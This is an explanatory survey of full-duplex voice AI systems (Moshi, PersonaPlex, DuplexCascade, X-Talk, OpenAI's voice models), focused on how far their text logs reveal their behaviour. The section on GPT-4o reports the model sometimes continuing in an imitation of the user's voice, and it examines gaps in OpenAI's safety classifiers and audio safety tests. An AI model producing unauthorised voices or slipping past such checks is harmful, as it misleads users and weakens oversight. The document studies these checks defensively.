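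| Physical situations | 23.8% | 46.3% | 56.9% |
| School mathematics | 8.7% | 12.2% | 16.1% |
| Llama Questions | 42.8% | 59.9% | 57.8% |

Adding a transcript of the user's speech improved accuracy on all five reasoning tests. It also completed the written record of the conversation, since Défossez and colleagues had left the user's words out of the original Moshi. The transcript comes from the same network that answers the question, so it is more informative than one from an outside speech recogniser. But Moshi still has direct access to the user's audio, so a correct transcript does not guarantee that the answer relies on the same interpretation.

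The transcript runs 480 ms behind the user's speech. Shorter delays led to more transcription errors and lower accuracy. Reasoning takes additional time, and the researchers tried to save some of it by having the model start reasoning before the question ends. For example, in "What is the capital of France, is it New York or Paris?", the model has enough information once the user has said "France".

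To find such points in the training data, Shih and colleagues used a separate language model and defined the completeness of a question after p of its N words as

ζ(p) = 1 − D(X_N ‖ X_p) / D(X_N ‖ X₀).

Here X_p is the probability distribution over the reasoning and answer given the first p words, and D is the KL divergence. If the divergence is 10 with no question and 0.4 after "France", the completeness is 1 − 0.4/10, or 0.96. With a threshold of 0.95, the reasoning in the training example would begin after "France". During a conversation, Moshi does not calculate this score and has to determine when to start reasoning on its own.

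Starting early saved time but lowered accuracy, and Moshi often failed to revise its reasoning when later words changed the question. The researchers then trained Moshi to prefer correct answers with short reasoning. On the easy science questions, the wait after the question ended fell from 49.2 to 12.0 steps, or about 3.9 seconds to 1 second. Accuracy rose slightly, from 62.8% to 65.4%.

This result is good for users but leaves auditors with less to read. It also suggests that much of the longer reasoning was not needed to reach the answer. A developer who needs fast replies therefore has a reason to shorten the written record even when the reasoning improves accuracy.

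### RetroThinker and visible corrections

In *RetroThinker*, Shih, Peng and colleagues (2026) taught Moshi to check and correct its reasoning. After each step, the model writes a mark for right or wrong. If the step is wrong, the model writes a corrected version and continues. The mistake remains in the text stream because the model cannot go back and change earlier output during a live conversation.

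In one example, the user says that a rug is 5 feet wider than a chair, and only later that the chair is 3 feet wide. Moshi first writes that the rug is 5 feet wide, then marks this as wrong and calculates 3 + 5 = 8. The couch in the question is 2 feet longer than twice the rug's width, so the final answer is 2 × 8 + 2 = 18 feet. Readers can see the early misunderstanding in the log because Moshi didn't keep only the corrected reasoning.

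The researchers first taught the format with artificial mistakes, such as changed numbers. They then used another LLM to find and correct Moshi's own mistakes. The table gives results on spoken school mathematics for two of the thresholds that set when reasoning starts in the training examples.

| Training | Accuracy, threshold 85% | Delay | Accuracy, threshold 95% | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
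| Early reasoning | 20% | 6.1 s | 23% | 7.0 s |
| With artificial mistakes | 19% | 6.6 s | 23% | 8.4 s |
| With Moshi's own mistakes too | 28% | 9.6 s | 24% | 8.8 s |

Training on artificial mistakes did not improve accuracy at either threshold. Since training can teach Moshi the correction format without improving its answers, a correction mark in the log is weak evidence that Moshi has found a real error. Training on Moshi's own mistakes helped much more at the 85% threshold than at the 95% threshold.

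After further training to keep the reasoning short, the best version was 11 percentage points more accurate than a model that starts reasoning only after the question, with nearly the same delay. But delays of several seconds are much longer than Moshi's original 200 ms, so written reasoning can remove much of the speed advantage of a single network on difficult questions.

Both reasoning studies judged accuracy from transcripts of Moshi's audio rather than from its text stream. The RetroThinker paper explains that the audio is what the user receives. Scoring the audio also avoids counting an answer as correct when Moshi writes the right word but says a different one.

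### Does the written reasoning drive the answer?

Training Moshi to write out its reasoning improves its answers. In the 2025 study, the original Moshi scored 8.7%, and a version trained on mathematics questions with written reasoning scored 17.5%. A version trained on the same questions without reasoning scored 3.5%, so the additional questions alone cannot explain the gain.

It is harder to tell whether a particular line of reasoning led to a particular answer, because Moshi can draw on the user's audio and its hidden representations at every step without passing all of this information through the text. The extra steps may also help by giving the network more time to compute, even if some of the words have little influence.

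To separate these possibilities, researchers could change the rug's width from 8 to 9 feet in Moshi's reasoning about the couch question, then let the model continue. If it answers 20 feet, the written number influenced the result. If it still answers 18, it may have used the audio or its hidden representations. RetroThinker complicates this test because it might correct the false number, so researchers would have to count those cases separately.

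They could also replace the reasoning with meaningless text of the same length. If accuracy stayed high, the extra computing time would matter more than the content. If accuracy fell, the content would probably matter, although unfamiliar text might also disrupt the model. Testing several kinds of replacement text would help distinguish these explanations.

The sound of a spoken question can also influence the answer, so speech requires one further test. Researchers could record "It's Paris, isn't it?" in a confident voice and in a doubtful one, then check whether Moshi agrees more often with the confident speaker. If it does, but its written reasoning includes only facts about France, then the reasoning is missing something that affected the answer.

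## PersonaPlex: why a full-duplex model misses interruptions

PersonaPlex, a full-duplex model from NVIDIA, often misses the first word when a user interrupts it. The model is a version of Moshi with an adjustable voice and role. Its text stream, like Moshi's, leaves out the user's words, so a reader can't tell from a log what the model missed.

In June 2026, *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* (Chang, Chang et al., MIT) linked PersonaPlex's missed interruptions to a delay inside the model. The paper found that PersonaPlex's hidden representations mostly predict its own speech while it talks and the user's speech while it listens. After an interruption, they take about 0.6 seconds to switch to predicting the user's speech.

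### A fault that the standard test missed

*PersonaPlex* (Roy, Raiman and colleagues, 2026) further trained Moshi on synthetic conversations, simulating interruptions by starting one speaker's audio before the other's had ended. On Full-Duplex-Bench, a widely used test of conversational timing, the released model responded to 95% of interruptions, after 0.24 seconds on average. An LLM judge rated its responses 4.29 out of 5.

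The model can have this fault and still get these scores because many interruptions in the test begin with words that hardly matter. A model that misses "Hold on" in "Hold on, what time is the meeting scheduled today?" can still answer the question. *EchoChain* (2026), another interruption benchmark, addresses a related gap in Full-Duplex-Bench, which measures when a model stops and resumes but not how well it reasons about what the user has just said.

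### Two scores for speaking and listening

Chang and colleagues first applied the logit lens to PersonaPlex while it listened to a question about renewable energy. After the user said "their" in "their pros and cons", the middle layers favoured the tokens "own" and "pro", although the text stream contained only padding. So the hidden layers were predicting the user's next word.

To follow this over time, the researchers computed two scores from the hidden representation at each step t:

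G(t) = ½ · [p(model's audio token at t) + p(model's text token at t)]
U(t) = p(user's audio token at t + 1).

G measures how strongly a layer predicts the model's own output, and U measures how strongly it predicts the user's next audio. PersonaPlex can predict the user's audio because Moshi also does. For audio, both scores use only the first of the eight tokens per step. The paper gives one formula for text and audio but does not explain how it applies to the audio tokens, which Moshi's smaller network chooses.

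The researchers averaged the scores over 100 synthetic conversations. In ordinary turn-taking, U was high while the user spoke and fell quickly afterwards, while G rose as the model prepared its reply. The last layers were an exception, because they have to produce the model's output even when that output is silence.

To interrupt PersonaPlex, the researchers asked it an open question, such as how antibiotics work, and started a new user utterance five seconds into its answer. For comparison, they played the same utterance when the model had not been speaking, and U rose almost immediately. After an interruption, U took 7 to 8 steps of 80 ms, or about 0.6 seconds, to recover, and G stayed high for about 20 steps, compared with about 5 without an interruption. Chang and colleagues call this delay state inertia.

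Some of the drop in U could come from the change of topic rather than from the model ignoring the user, because a remark about a neighbour's puppy is hard to predict in the middle of an answer about antibiotics. The researchers also note that the scores can be noisy for individual conversations.

### A benchmark that puts the decisive word first

Chang and colleagues built the Zero-Buffer Benchmark to test whether the delay affects the answers. Each interruption begins with the word needed to answer it, as in "Submarine flies in the clouds, right?" A model that misses "Submarine" receives only "flies in the clouds, right?" and may agree.

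The benchmark has 50 subjects, each with one true and one false statement. For example, the banana is yellow in one question and red in the other. A recogniser transcribes the model's spoken reply, and an LLM judges whether the answer is correct and whether it names the first word or a direct synonym.

Both measures have weaknesses. A model that agreed with everything could get up to 50% of the answers right, and PersonaPlex scored 49% even without interruptions. Chang and colleagues do not report true and false statements separately, so this score is weak evidence of how well the model understood the questions. The first-word measure is closer to what they want to test, but it counts a plain "yes" as a miss even if the model recognised the word. A model might also guess "banana" from "is a yellow fruit" without recognising the word itself.

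### Adding a push toward listening

The researchers then tried to shorten the delay with activation steering. They sorted the steps of the original 100 conversations by their average scores in layers 12 to 24. For PersonaPlex, a step counted as speaking if G was at least about 3% and U was below about 2%, and as listening if the reverse was true. The steering vector is the difference between the two averages:

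μ = (average h over listening steps) − (average h over speaking steps).

When a detector notices that the user has started to speak, the system adds this vector at layer 23 for three steps, with decreasing strength:

h′ = h + 5.5 · (1 − k/3) · μ, for k = 0, 1, 2.

The multipliers are therefore about 5.5, 3.7 and 1.8. The whole intervention lasts 240 ms and requires no training. The table shows the results for PersonaPlex, Moshi and Raon-SpeechChat, a full-duplex model from Krafton.

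| Model and measure | No interruption | Interruption | Interruption with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaPlex, correct answer | 49% | 28% | 45% |
| PersonaPlex, first word named | 74% | 40% | 72% |
| Moshi, correct answer | 43% | 22% | 34% |
| Moshi, first word named | 67% | 29% | 64% |
| Raon, correct answer | 10% | 3% | 17% |
| Raon, first word named | 29% | 16% | 24% |

Chang and colleagues also report how much of the loss steering recovers:

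recovery = (steered − interrupted) / (uninterrupted − interrupted).

For PersonaPlex's first-word score, this is (72 − 40) / (74 − 40), or 94%. For Raon's correct answers it is 200%, so the steered model did better than it had without any interruption. Undoing a delay cannot explain this extra improvement, which may be chance, since there were only 100 questions. The first-word gains for PersonaPlex and Moshi are far larger than the standard errors of 2 to 5 percentage points, but Raon's gain of 8 points is not.

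The PersonaPlex results may be somewhat inflated because the researchers tuned the layer, strength and duration on the benchmark itself. Tuning is unlikely to explain the whole gain, since the same settings worked on Moshi, but that evidence is limited because the two models are closely related and were tested on the same questions.

### Side effects and false alarms

Steering changed the quality ratings on Full-Duplex-Bench's interruption questions by no more than the margin of error. PersonaPlex's rating rose from 3.34 to 3.41 out of 5, Moshi's fell from 3.45 to 3.36, and Raon's stayed at 2.41.

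The method also depends on detecting when the user starts to speak. Chang and colleagues used a detector that responds to sound energy, and they acknowledge that noisy rooms and several speakers would require a more robust one. When they added the vector at the wrong moments, answer quality declined gradually as these false alarms became more frequent.

Even in a quiet room, many sounds from the user are not interruptions. Listeners often say "uh-huh" or "right" without wanting to take over. Researchers call these utterances backchannels. *Controlling Backchannels in Streamable Full-duplex Models* (Züfle, Polák et al., 2026) reports 574 backchannels among 1,888 utterances in 137 minutes of human conversation. An energy detector could treat many of them as interruptions.

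### What a pipeline's log would show

In a pipeline, the recogniser's log would show that a word was missing, just as it showed "Amante" in place of "mountie". If the log contained only "flies in the clouds, right?", an engineer could look for the fault in the recogniser or in the detector that starts it.

PersonaPlex's text stream might contain only "Yes, that's right" whether the model missed "Submarine" or recognised it and agreed anyway. *SteerablePlex* (Zheng, Züfle and colleagues, 2026) uses an outside recogniser to supply the user's words in a system built on PersonaPlex. If that recogniser recognised "Submarine" and PersonaPlex did not, an engineer reading the transcript might wrongly blame the model's factual knowledge for the reply.

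Chang and colleagues needed access to the weights, two new scores and a purpose-built benchmark to find what a pipeline's log of a single conversation could have shown. But their analysis also produced an estimate of how long the delay lasts and a vector for counteracting it, which a transcript cannot provide.

### What steering shows about the cause

The steering result is stronger evidence than the two scores alone because steering changes the models' output. A brief change at layer 23 can make PersonaPlex and Moshi much more likely to name the first word of an interruption. The models can therefore use that word under these conditions, so neither the audio nor the codec causes the failure.

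It is less clear that the vector works by removing the delay. U recovers immediately under steering, but the method itself partly explains this. The researchers selected the listening steps for their high U, so adding a vector that points toward those steps should raise U even if the model processes the user's speech no better.

Another reason for caution is that the strongest push is 5.5 times the average difference between speaking and listening, which may take the model well outside its normal range. Chang and colleagues report no comparison with random vectors of the same size, so their evidence does not rule out that any strong disturbance would help by interrupting the model's own speech.

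Related experiments make this less likely but don't rule it out. In *Reference-Guided Turn-Taking Style Transfer for Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied Moshi, a further-trained version of Moshi, and PersonaPlex. They compared silent moments just before the model started to speak with moments when it stayed silent, and used the difference in activations as a steering vector at layer 30. Switching from a moderate push against speaking to an equal push towards it raised the share of time the models spoke by 14 to 27 percentage points. Random vectors of the same size changed it by at most 5.6 points. A vector's direction can therefore matter much more than its size in these models, but these experiments used weaker pushes and measured a different behaviour.

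The same study suggests another explanation for the MIT result. A linear classifier could detect almost perfectly from the first layer whether the model was speaking, because the model's own recent speech is part of its input. Chang and colleagues found that speaking and listening steps form separate clusters in most layers, which they take as support for their vector. But the clusters could reflect only whether the model is talking. In that case, the vector may make later layers respond as if the model were silent. This would still be a useful repair, but it would not show that slow switching caused the fault.

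Steering vectors can also change properties that their names do not suggest. In *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, Kuli (2026) built emotion vectors for a compressed version of Moshi. When Kuli steered the model towards anger, a classifier gave its speech an average probability of 33% for happy and only 18% for angry, although a probe could tell the two emotions apart in the hidden representations. The vectors for anger, happiness and surprise pointed in similar directions. Random vectors had little effect on the emotion, so the effect was specific to the emotion vectors.

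Chang and colleagues found that after an interruption, later steps attend less to the user's first few steps of audio, and that steering brings this attention back close to its normal level. The early audio remains in the model's context, so the model may miss words because it doesn't attend back to that audio, even though it receives it. A probe trained to identify the first word could test this. If the probe succeeded on interruptions where the reply missed that word, information about the word would be present in the model but not used in the reply.

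Researchers could also check whether the longest delays occur in the conversations where the model misses the first word. A stronger test would reverse the experiment by pushing a silent model toward the speaking state just as the user starts talking. If the model then missed the first word, that would be evidence that the state itself causes the fault.

### Steering that leaves a readable trace

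Zheng and colleagues control PersonaPlex by inserting written instructions, such as "Ask for a latte", into its text stream during the conversation. A separate LLM follows the conversation and decides which instruction to send, but it makes a new decision only every two seconds, so it could not correct a delay of 0.6 seconds. A log of the text stream would show these instructions, although the model may not follow them. It would not show a vector added to the model's hidden representations, so an operator would have to record each such intervention separately.

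Züfle and colleagues trained a small network to predict from PersonaPlex's hidden representations when a backchannel would be appropriate. When the predicted probability is high enough, the system inserts a special token into the text stream, which prompts the model to say a word such as "yeah". Human raters gave the timing 4.37 out of 5, compared with 4.34 for real backchannels and 3.77 for randomly placed ones. But at the normal setting, the model started talking during 58% of the user's pauses in a synthetic test, up from 48%. The log would show when the system had triggered a backchannel, but not why the network gave that moment a high probability.

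## DuplexCascade and X-Talk: pipelines rebuilt for fast conversation

A pipeline's transcript can reveal a missed word that PersonaPlex's text stream does not show, but most pipelines wait for a silence before replying. DuplexCascade and X-Talk are meant to show that a pipeline can keep its readable stages without this wait, which designers of full-duplex models often treat as unavoidable. DuplexCascade passes text between its stages every 0.6 seconds, and X-Talk runs many small modules in parallel.

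### How DuplexCascade decides when to speak

*DuplexCascade* (Yang, Fujita and Sudo, 2026) connects a streaming recogniser, the LLM Qwen2-7B-Instruct and a streaming synthesiser. Every 0.6 seconds, the system sends the LLM a "micro-turn" containing the newly recognised words, or a silence token if there are none. The LLM responds to each micro-turn with a control token, sometimes followed by a short piece of the reply, which the synthesiser starts to speak.

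Most pipelines rely on a voice activity detector, a separate program that treats a long enough silence as the end of a turn. DuplexCascade uses its control tokens instead.

| Meaning of the control token | What the system does |
|---|---|
| The user is still speaking | Stays silent |
| The user has finished | Starts its reply |
| The user is interrupting | Stops its reply |
| The user said something like "okay" | Continues its reply |
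| The user is thinking | Waits |

Suppose a user says "What time does the last train", pauses for a second, and adds "to Leeds leave?" A silence detector with a half-second threshold would end the turn during the pause. DuplexCascade's LLM receives the unfinished sentence and can wait for the rest.

The LLM learned this from 50,000 written dialogues, without any audio. Yang and colleagues cut the dialogues into short pieces and inserted pauses, interruptions and acknowledgements at random. For example, each long reply had a 30% chance of being cut off by the user's next question. Training took five hours on eight processors. Li and Chu (2026) object in *Decoupling Turn-Taking from Semantics* that artificial text dialogues do not reproduce the timing of real conversation. They trained a similar pipeline on transcripts of recorded telephone calls instead.

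An operator can log the recognised words, the control token and the piece of reply for every micro-turn. When a user interrupts with "Submarine flies in the clouds, right?", the control token, read alongside the transcript, helps show where an error occurred. If "Submarine" reached the LLM but the LLM chose the token for an acknowledgement, it misjudged the interruption. If it chose the right token and then agreed with the false statement, the error is in the answer. *TurnBench* (2026) points out that full-duplex speech models expose no direct turn-taking decisions of this type.

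The log still does not show why the LLM chose a token. Like FLM-Audio's log, it may also contain words the user never heard, because the system writes about ten tokens at a time.

### Turn-taking results

Yang and colleagues used the first version of Full-Duplex-Bench, which plays recordings to a system and checks whether it takes the turn. The system should take the turn when the user finishes or interrupts, but not when the user only pauses. In a fourth test, the system should give at most short acknowledgements while the user talks. An LLM judge rates the relevance of replies to interruptions from 0 to 5.

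A second version, DuplexCascade-β, can play a recorded acknowledgement while the user is speaking. The scores for the other three systems come from earlier papers.

| System | Speaks during a synthetic pause | Speaks during a recorded pause | Replies when the user finishes | Delay of that reply | Relevance after an interruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DuplexCascade | 5.8% | 22.2% | 83.2% | 1.72 s | 4.02 |
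| DuplexCascade-β | 34.3% | 45.8% | 89.9% | 0.57 s | 4.01 |
| PersonaPlex | 35.8% | 43.1% | 90.8% | 0.17 s | 4.29 |
| Moshi | 98.5% | 98.0% | 94.1% | 0.27 s | 0.77 |
| Freeze-Omni | 64.2% | 48.1% | 33.6% | 0.95 s | 3.62 |

The first version rarely talks over a pause, but it takes 1.7 seconds to reply, which would feel slow in a conversation between people. The second version replies three times as fast but talks over pauses about as often as PersonaPlex. Both use micro-turns of 0.6 seconds, so passing text between stages does not by itself require a 1.7-second delay. On average, a micro-turn ends about 0.3 seconds after the speaker's last word. When Yang and colleagues tried micro-turns of different lengths, the delay grew steadily with length, and turn-taking was most accurate at 1.2 seconds.

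The overall turn-taking score is the average share of correct decisions across five sets of recordings. DuplexCascade scores 85.8%, PersonaPlex 75.9% and Moshi 39.5%. Silence is the correct choice in three of the five sets, so a system that never spoke would score 60% and beat Moshi. The results for each set are therefore more informative than the average.

Small differences in the table mean little, because results for the same model vary between papers. PersonaPlex talks over 35.8% of synthetic pauses in this table, but 58.4% in the benchmark's public results, reproduced in *An LLM Is All You Need* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026), and 68.1% in the tests in *D2* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Newer speech models perform better. *AdaptDuplex* (2026) reports a model that talks over 12.3% of synthetic pauses and 28.4% of recorded ones, yet replies within 0.08 seconds on average. DuplexCascade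 still talks over slightly fewer pauses, but it replies much more slowly.

An independent test, *DuplexAct-Bench* (Xing, Ding and colleagues, 2026), is less favourable to DuplexCascade. It interrupted 12 systems while they were speaking. To succeed, a system had to stop in time, start a valid response in time and score at least 2.5 out of 5 for content. DuplexCascade succeeded in 7.3% of trials, Freeze-Omni in 9.9%, Moshi in 26.1% and PersonaPlex in 35.7%. On Full-Duplex-Bench, DuplexCascade took the turn after 95.5% of interruptions, but that measure does not require a system to stop promptly or give a good answer.

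Xing and colleagues do not analyse why DuplexCascade failed. The white noise they added to all user audio may have affected the recogniser, although earlier studies disagree on whether noise hurts pipelines more than speech models. Researchers could check DuplexCascade's log to see whether the interrupting words reached the LLM and which control token it produced, so this failure should be easier to investigate than PersonaPlex's.

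### Answer quality with the same language model

VoiceBench tests the content of answers to spoken questions in nine parts, including general knowledge, reasoning, following instructions and refusing harmful requests. Six parts give percentages and three give ratings out of 5, which are multiplied by 20 before all nine are averaged. DuplexCascade scores 65.4, compared with 30.6 for PersonaPlex and 29.5 for Moshi. Much of that gap may come from the underlying language models, since DuplexCascade builds on Qwen2 and the other two build on Helium.

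Comparisons between systems that use the same LLM are more useful, as in Billa's matched pipelines. Freeze-Omni feeds speech directly into a frozen Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the LLM that DuplexCascade uses. Li and Chu compared their pipeline with its unmodified LLM, Qwen3-4B, which received complete transcripts. Chang, Liu and colleagues converted Qwen3-Omni, which normally takes turns, into a full-duplex model that updates every 80 ms.

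| Full-duplex system | Score | Turn-based system with the same LLM | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DuplexCascade | 65.4 | Recogniser and Qwen2-7B | 69.7 |
| Freeze-Omni | 55.2 | Recogniser and Qwen2-7B | 69.7 |
| Li and Chu's pipeline | 64.8 | Recogniser and Qwen3-4B | 64.9 |
| Converted Qwen3-Omni | 70.1 | Original Qwen3-Omni | 86.8 |

Li and Chu used only four parts of VoiceBench, and the Qwen3-Omni scores cover the first 200 questions of each part, so only the first two rows are directly comparable. Within each row, the two text pipelines lost between 0.1 and 4.3 points in full-duplex conversation, while the converted speech model lost 16.7. This supports the argument that text between the stages helps preserve the LLM's abilities, but doesn't prove it, because the systems also differ in training data and in how much of the LLM the researchers changed. Even DuplexCascade and Freeze-Omni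 differ in speech recognition and training.

Shorter pieces of text can also make the LLM perform worse. Li and Chu tried two recognisers based on the same Whisper model. Their pipeline scored 62.1 with the one that delivered text phrase by phrase and 54.8 with the one that delivered it almost word by word. More frequent updates give the LLM more chances to react, but they also scatter control tokens through the user's sentence. High answer quality does not guarantee good timing either. The final version of Li and Chu's pipeline talked over 82.5% of synthetic pauses.

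Tests of complete products rarely control for the LLM. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested five speech models and a conventional pipeline of Whisper, GPT-4o and a synthesiser on 100 human recordings. The tasks required calling functions, for example to book a flight. The pipeline took an average of 10.1 seconds to reach the substance of its answer, compared with 4.3 to 8.4 seconds for the speech models. It also completed only 17.6% of the tasks in which the speaker corrected a detail mid-sentence, compared with 58.8% for GPT-Realtime. This was an ordinary pipeline with a different LLM from its competitors, so the results do not show what a redesigned pipeline could do.

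### How X-Talk runs its modules in parallel

*X-Talk* (Liu, Duan et al., 2025) argues that researchers have underestimated modular speech systems. Unlike DuplexCascade, X-Talk uses a voice activity detector, which runs on the user's device after background noise is removed. As soon as the detector picks up speech, the device pauses any reply that is playing and notifies the server.

The server's modules communicate through an event bus, a shared channel where each module publishes its results and receives those it needs. The recogniser publishes text while the user is talking. If a recogniser normally needs a whole recording, X-Talk repeatedly transcribes the audio received so far and treats the beginning of the text as final once it stops changing. When the user finishes, the LLM calls a tool such as a web search or streams a reply to the synthesiser clause by clause. Other modules identify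 the speaker, their emotion and background sounds without delaying the reply.

Every module's input and output passes through the bus as a structured event, so an operator could record the provisional and final transcripts, the speaker's identity, the tool calls and the reply text. Each event belongs to a known module, which makes errors easier to locate.

With its default modules, X-Talk took 272 to 610 ms to start replying to English speech lasting between 5 seconds and a minute. Adding the 500 ms of silence that the detector needs to end a turn brings the wait to about 0.8 to 1.1 seconds, so "sub-second" is accurate for most of the tests but not all. Again without the 500 ms, replacing the default recogniser with one that starts only after the user has finished raised the delay to 3.7 seconds for a one-minute recording, and using a newer synthesiser raised it to between 1.3 and 2.1 seconds.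 A smaller LLM was often slower than the default because it called more tools before answering.

Liu and colleagues also claim that X-Talk handles interruptions and complex audio better than most open end-to-end models. But the paper reports only X-Talk's own latency and does not compare turn-taking or answer quality, so these claims remain untested.

X-Talk's rule for avoiding false interruptions illustrates the risk. The server ignores any sound shorter than half a second and resumes the reply. This filters out coughs, but it can also filter out a quick "no" or "stop". Pipelines do have trouble with brief remarks. In five of the seven pipelines that *EVA-Bench* (2026) tested, when a conversation ended because the system stopped responding, the user's last turn had fewer than five words in 52 to 68% of cases. An engineer can find and change such a rule in X-Talk, but correcting a similar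 behavior in a speech-to-speech model would require retraining or steering.

### What text between the stages leaves out

A text pipeline loses the acoustic surplus, the information in the audio that the transcript lacks. In full-duplex conversation, this loss affects the timing of replies as well as their content. "You're leaving on Tuesday" can be a complete question or the start of a longer sentence, and the speaker's pitch often shows which. DuplexCascade's LLM has only the words and the silences. *Enabling Proactive Spoken Turns via a Generalized Style-Aware Full-Duplex Framework* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a separate controller that processes the user's and the assistant's audio and chooses among five actions, such as replying, interrupting or giving a short acknowledgement. An operator could log these actions, but finding the reasons for them would require interpreting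 the controller's hidden representations.

Sounds that aren't words can disappear completely. If a user sighs or laughs and the recogniser outputs nothing, DuplexCascade's LLM receives the token for silence. The log would then wrongly show that the user was silent, which is worse than having no record because an auditor might believe it.

Overlapping speech is difficult because the LLM reads a single sequence. Suppose the assistant is listing trains at nine, half past nine and ten, and the user says "yes" on hearing "half past nine". The LLM may already have generated the whole list, so the "yes" appears after "ten" in the sequence and the LLM cannot tell which train the user wants. Li and Chu acknowledge that merging two audio channels into one sequence loses timing information. Timestamps would help if the LLM could use them.

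A plain transcript also doesn't show who is speaking or to whom. A later version of Full-Duplex-Bench tests this by playing other speech while the system is talking. Li and Chu's pipeline resumed its reply 98% of the time after a user's acknowledgement, but only 44% when the user spoke to someone else and 36% when the voice came from the background. Moshi resumed in only 19% and 7% of the last two cases, even though it processes the audio directly.

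### Labels beside the transcript

The usual remedy is to add labels such as "speaker 2, annoyed" to the transcript, as X-Talk does for emotion and speaker identity. If the LLM apologises for no apparent reason, a developer may find the label "annoyed" in the log of its input.

Let L be the label, A the audio, T the transcript and Y the correct answer. Adding the label reduces the acoustic surplus to

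I(A;Y|T,L) = I(A;Y|T) − I(L;Y|T).

The last term is the information the label contributes, which can't exceed log₂ k bits for a label with k possible values. A label with seven possible emotions therefore adds at most 2.8 bits, however long the sentence is.

The choice of categories is usually a bigger problem than their number. A customer who says "I ordered two coffees" can stress "two" to mean that the number is wrong, or "coffees" to mean that the drink is wrong. The customer is annoyed in both cases, so the transcript and the label are identical. If both complaints are equally likely and the stress always distinguishes them, the transcript and label together lose one bit of information, which only a label for the stressed word would recover. Labels for whole sentences also miss changes of tone within a sentence, and the LLM can't check a wrong label against the sound.

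X-Talk tries to avoid fixed categories by using a model that describes the last 15 seconds of audio in ordinary language. These captions can mention a barking dog or a trembling voice without needing a category for either. But the model runs only at intervals and the reply does not wait for it, so a caption may arrive too late or describe an earlier moment. The captioning model is also a neural network that selects what to mention.

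Another option is to give the LLM the audio and keep the later stages readable. The system by Chen, He and colleagues feeds speech tokens to a frozen Qwen3-Omni with small trained additions. Every 80 ms, the LLM outputs either a piece of a word or a token for pausing, starting or stopping. A separate speech generator receives only this output, not the LLM's hidden representations. On Full-Duplex-Bench, the system talked over 17.0% of synthetic pauses and replied to 99.7% of finished turns after 0.44 seconds. Its answers to interruptions scored only 2.7 out of 5 for relevance. An operator can read the system's words and turn-taking decisions, but needs a separate recogniser to transcribe the user's speech.

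## OpenAI's voice models: auditing a closed system from outside

Researchers could examine Moshi and PersonaPlex layer by layer because the developers published the models' weights. OpenAI does not publish the weights of its voice models, so outsiders have to work with the input and output audio, the text and event records that OpenAI's service returns, and the company's own reports. The text records can include a transcript of the user's words, but the transcript does not necessarily show how the voice model interpreted them.

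### GPT-4o's voice mode and the checks around it

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes the original ChatGPT Voice as a pipeline of three models. GPT-4o replaced all three in 2024. The same neural network processes all of GPT-4o's inputs and outputs, according to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI's report on the model's risks and safety tests.

OpenAI still transcribed conversations, but used the transcripts for safety checks rather than as input to the language model. It ran its existing text moderation classifier over transcripts of the user's speech and GPT-4o's replies, and blocked the output in certain high-severity categories.

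During testing, GPT-4o occasionally continued speaking in a voice that resembled the user's. The news site The Decoder describes a case in which the model shouted "No!" and then went on in a voice like the user's. A check on text cannot catch this fault, because the transcript could look ordinary. OpenAI therefore added a classifier that compares the voice with the approved one while GPT-4o is speaking and blocks the output if they don't match.

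OpenAI reports two measures of this classifier's accuracy:

precision = correct alarms / all alarms
recall = correct alarms / all unauthorised voices.

In internal tests, the classifier caught every deviation that OpenAI considered meaningful, both in English and in other languages (recall of 1.0). Its precision was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages, so about one alarm in 20 to 25 was false.

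The card does not give the number of test recordings, so the perfect recall is hard to interpret. If a classifier catches all n deviations in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. That is 3% for n = 100 and 0.1% for n = 3,000.

Precision also depends on how common unauthorised voices are. If half of the test recordings contained one, a precision of 0.96 would imply false alarms on about 4.2% of the normal recordings. If only one real conversation in 1,000 contained an unauthorised voice, the same classifier would raise about 42 false alarms for each correct detection. OpenAI acknowledges that the system may disconnect more non-English conversations than necessary.

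### What the 2024 safety tests could miss

OpenAI built many of its voice tests from existing text tests. It converted written prompts into speech with a synthesiser, gave the audio to GPT-4o and usually scored only the words of the reply. By this measure, 93% of spoken replies were not unsafe, compared with 95% of written ones, and OpenAI concluded that training to refuse harmful requests carried over from text to speech. However, a reply with acceptable words in a threatening tone would have passed. Moshi's developers acknowledged the same gap in their own safety test.

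According to the card, synthetic prompts may also not represent the intonation, background noise and overlapping speech of real users, and an apparent mistake by the model may come from the synthesiser. OpenAI also reports anecdotal evidence that poor audio and interruptions made GPT-4o's safety behaviour less reliable. More than 100 outside testers, who spoke 45 languages between them, looked for problems that the standard tests did not cover.

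These tests measure what GPT-4o does, which may differ from what it encodes. For example, OpenAI trained the model to refuse to identify people by their voices, and the share of correct refusals rose from 83% to 98%. The model's hidden representations may still contain the speaker's identity, just as Ultravox's contained emotional information that it did not use in its answers. Outsiders cannot check this because they cannot probe GPT-4o's representations.

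### GPT-Realtime-2 and GPT-Live

ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a model from the GPT-4o era until July 2026, according to Willison (2026). Developers could use newer models through OpenAI's Realtime API, including GPT-Realtime-2, released in May 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new voice model brings GPT-5-level reasoning to real-time conversations* reports that GPT-Realtime-2 has five reasoning levels, with "low" as the default to keep replies fast. At the "high" level, it scored 96.6% on the audio reasoning test Big Bench Audio, compared with 81.4% for GPT-Realtime-1.5.

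GPT-Realtime-2 can say phrases such as "let me check that" while it works on a request. These fill the wait and show the user that it is working, but they don't record its reasoning. RetroThinker's text stream, by contrast, contains the intermediate steps and corrections.

GPT-Live, which OpenAI introduced on 8 July 2026, is full-duplex. According to OpenAI, it decides many times per second whether to speak, listen, pause, interrupt or call a tool. It can also hand a difficult question to another model (GPT-5.5 at launch) and keep talking while that model works, which OpenAI calls delegation.

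OpenAI gave developers access to GPT-Live-1 through its API on 10 September (*Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, 2026). Developers can pair it with an OpenAI model such as GPT-6 Astra or with another company's model. OpenAI reports that GPT-Live-1 scored 30 percentage points higher than GPT-Realtime-2.1 on Full-Duplex-Bench.

### Two versions of what the user said

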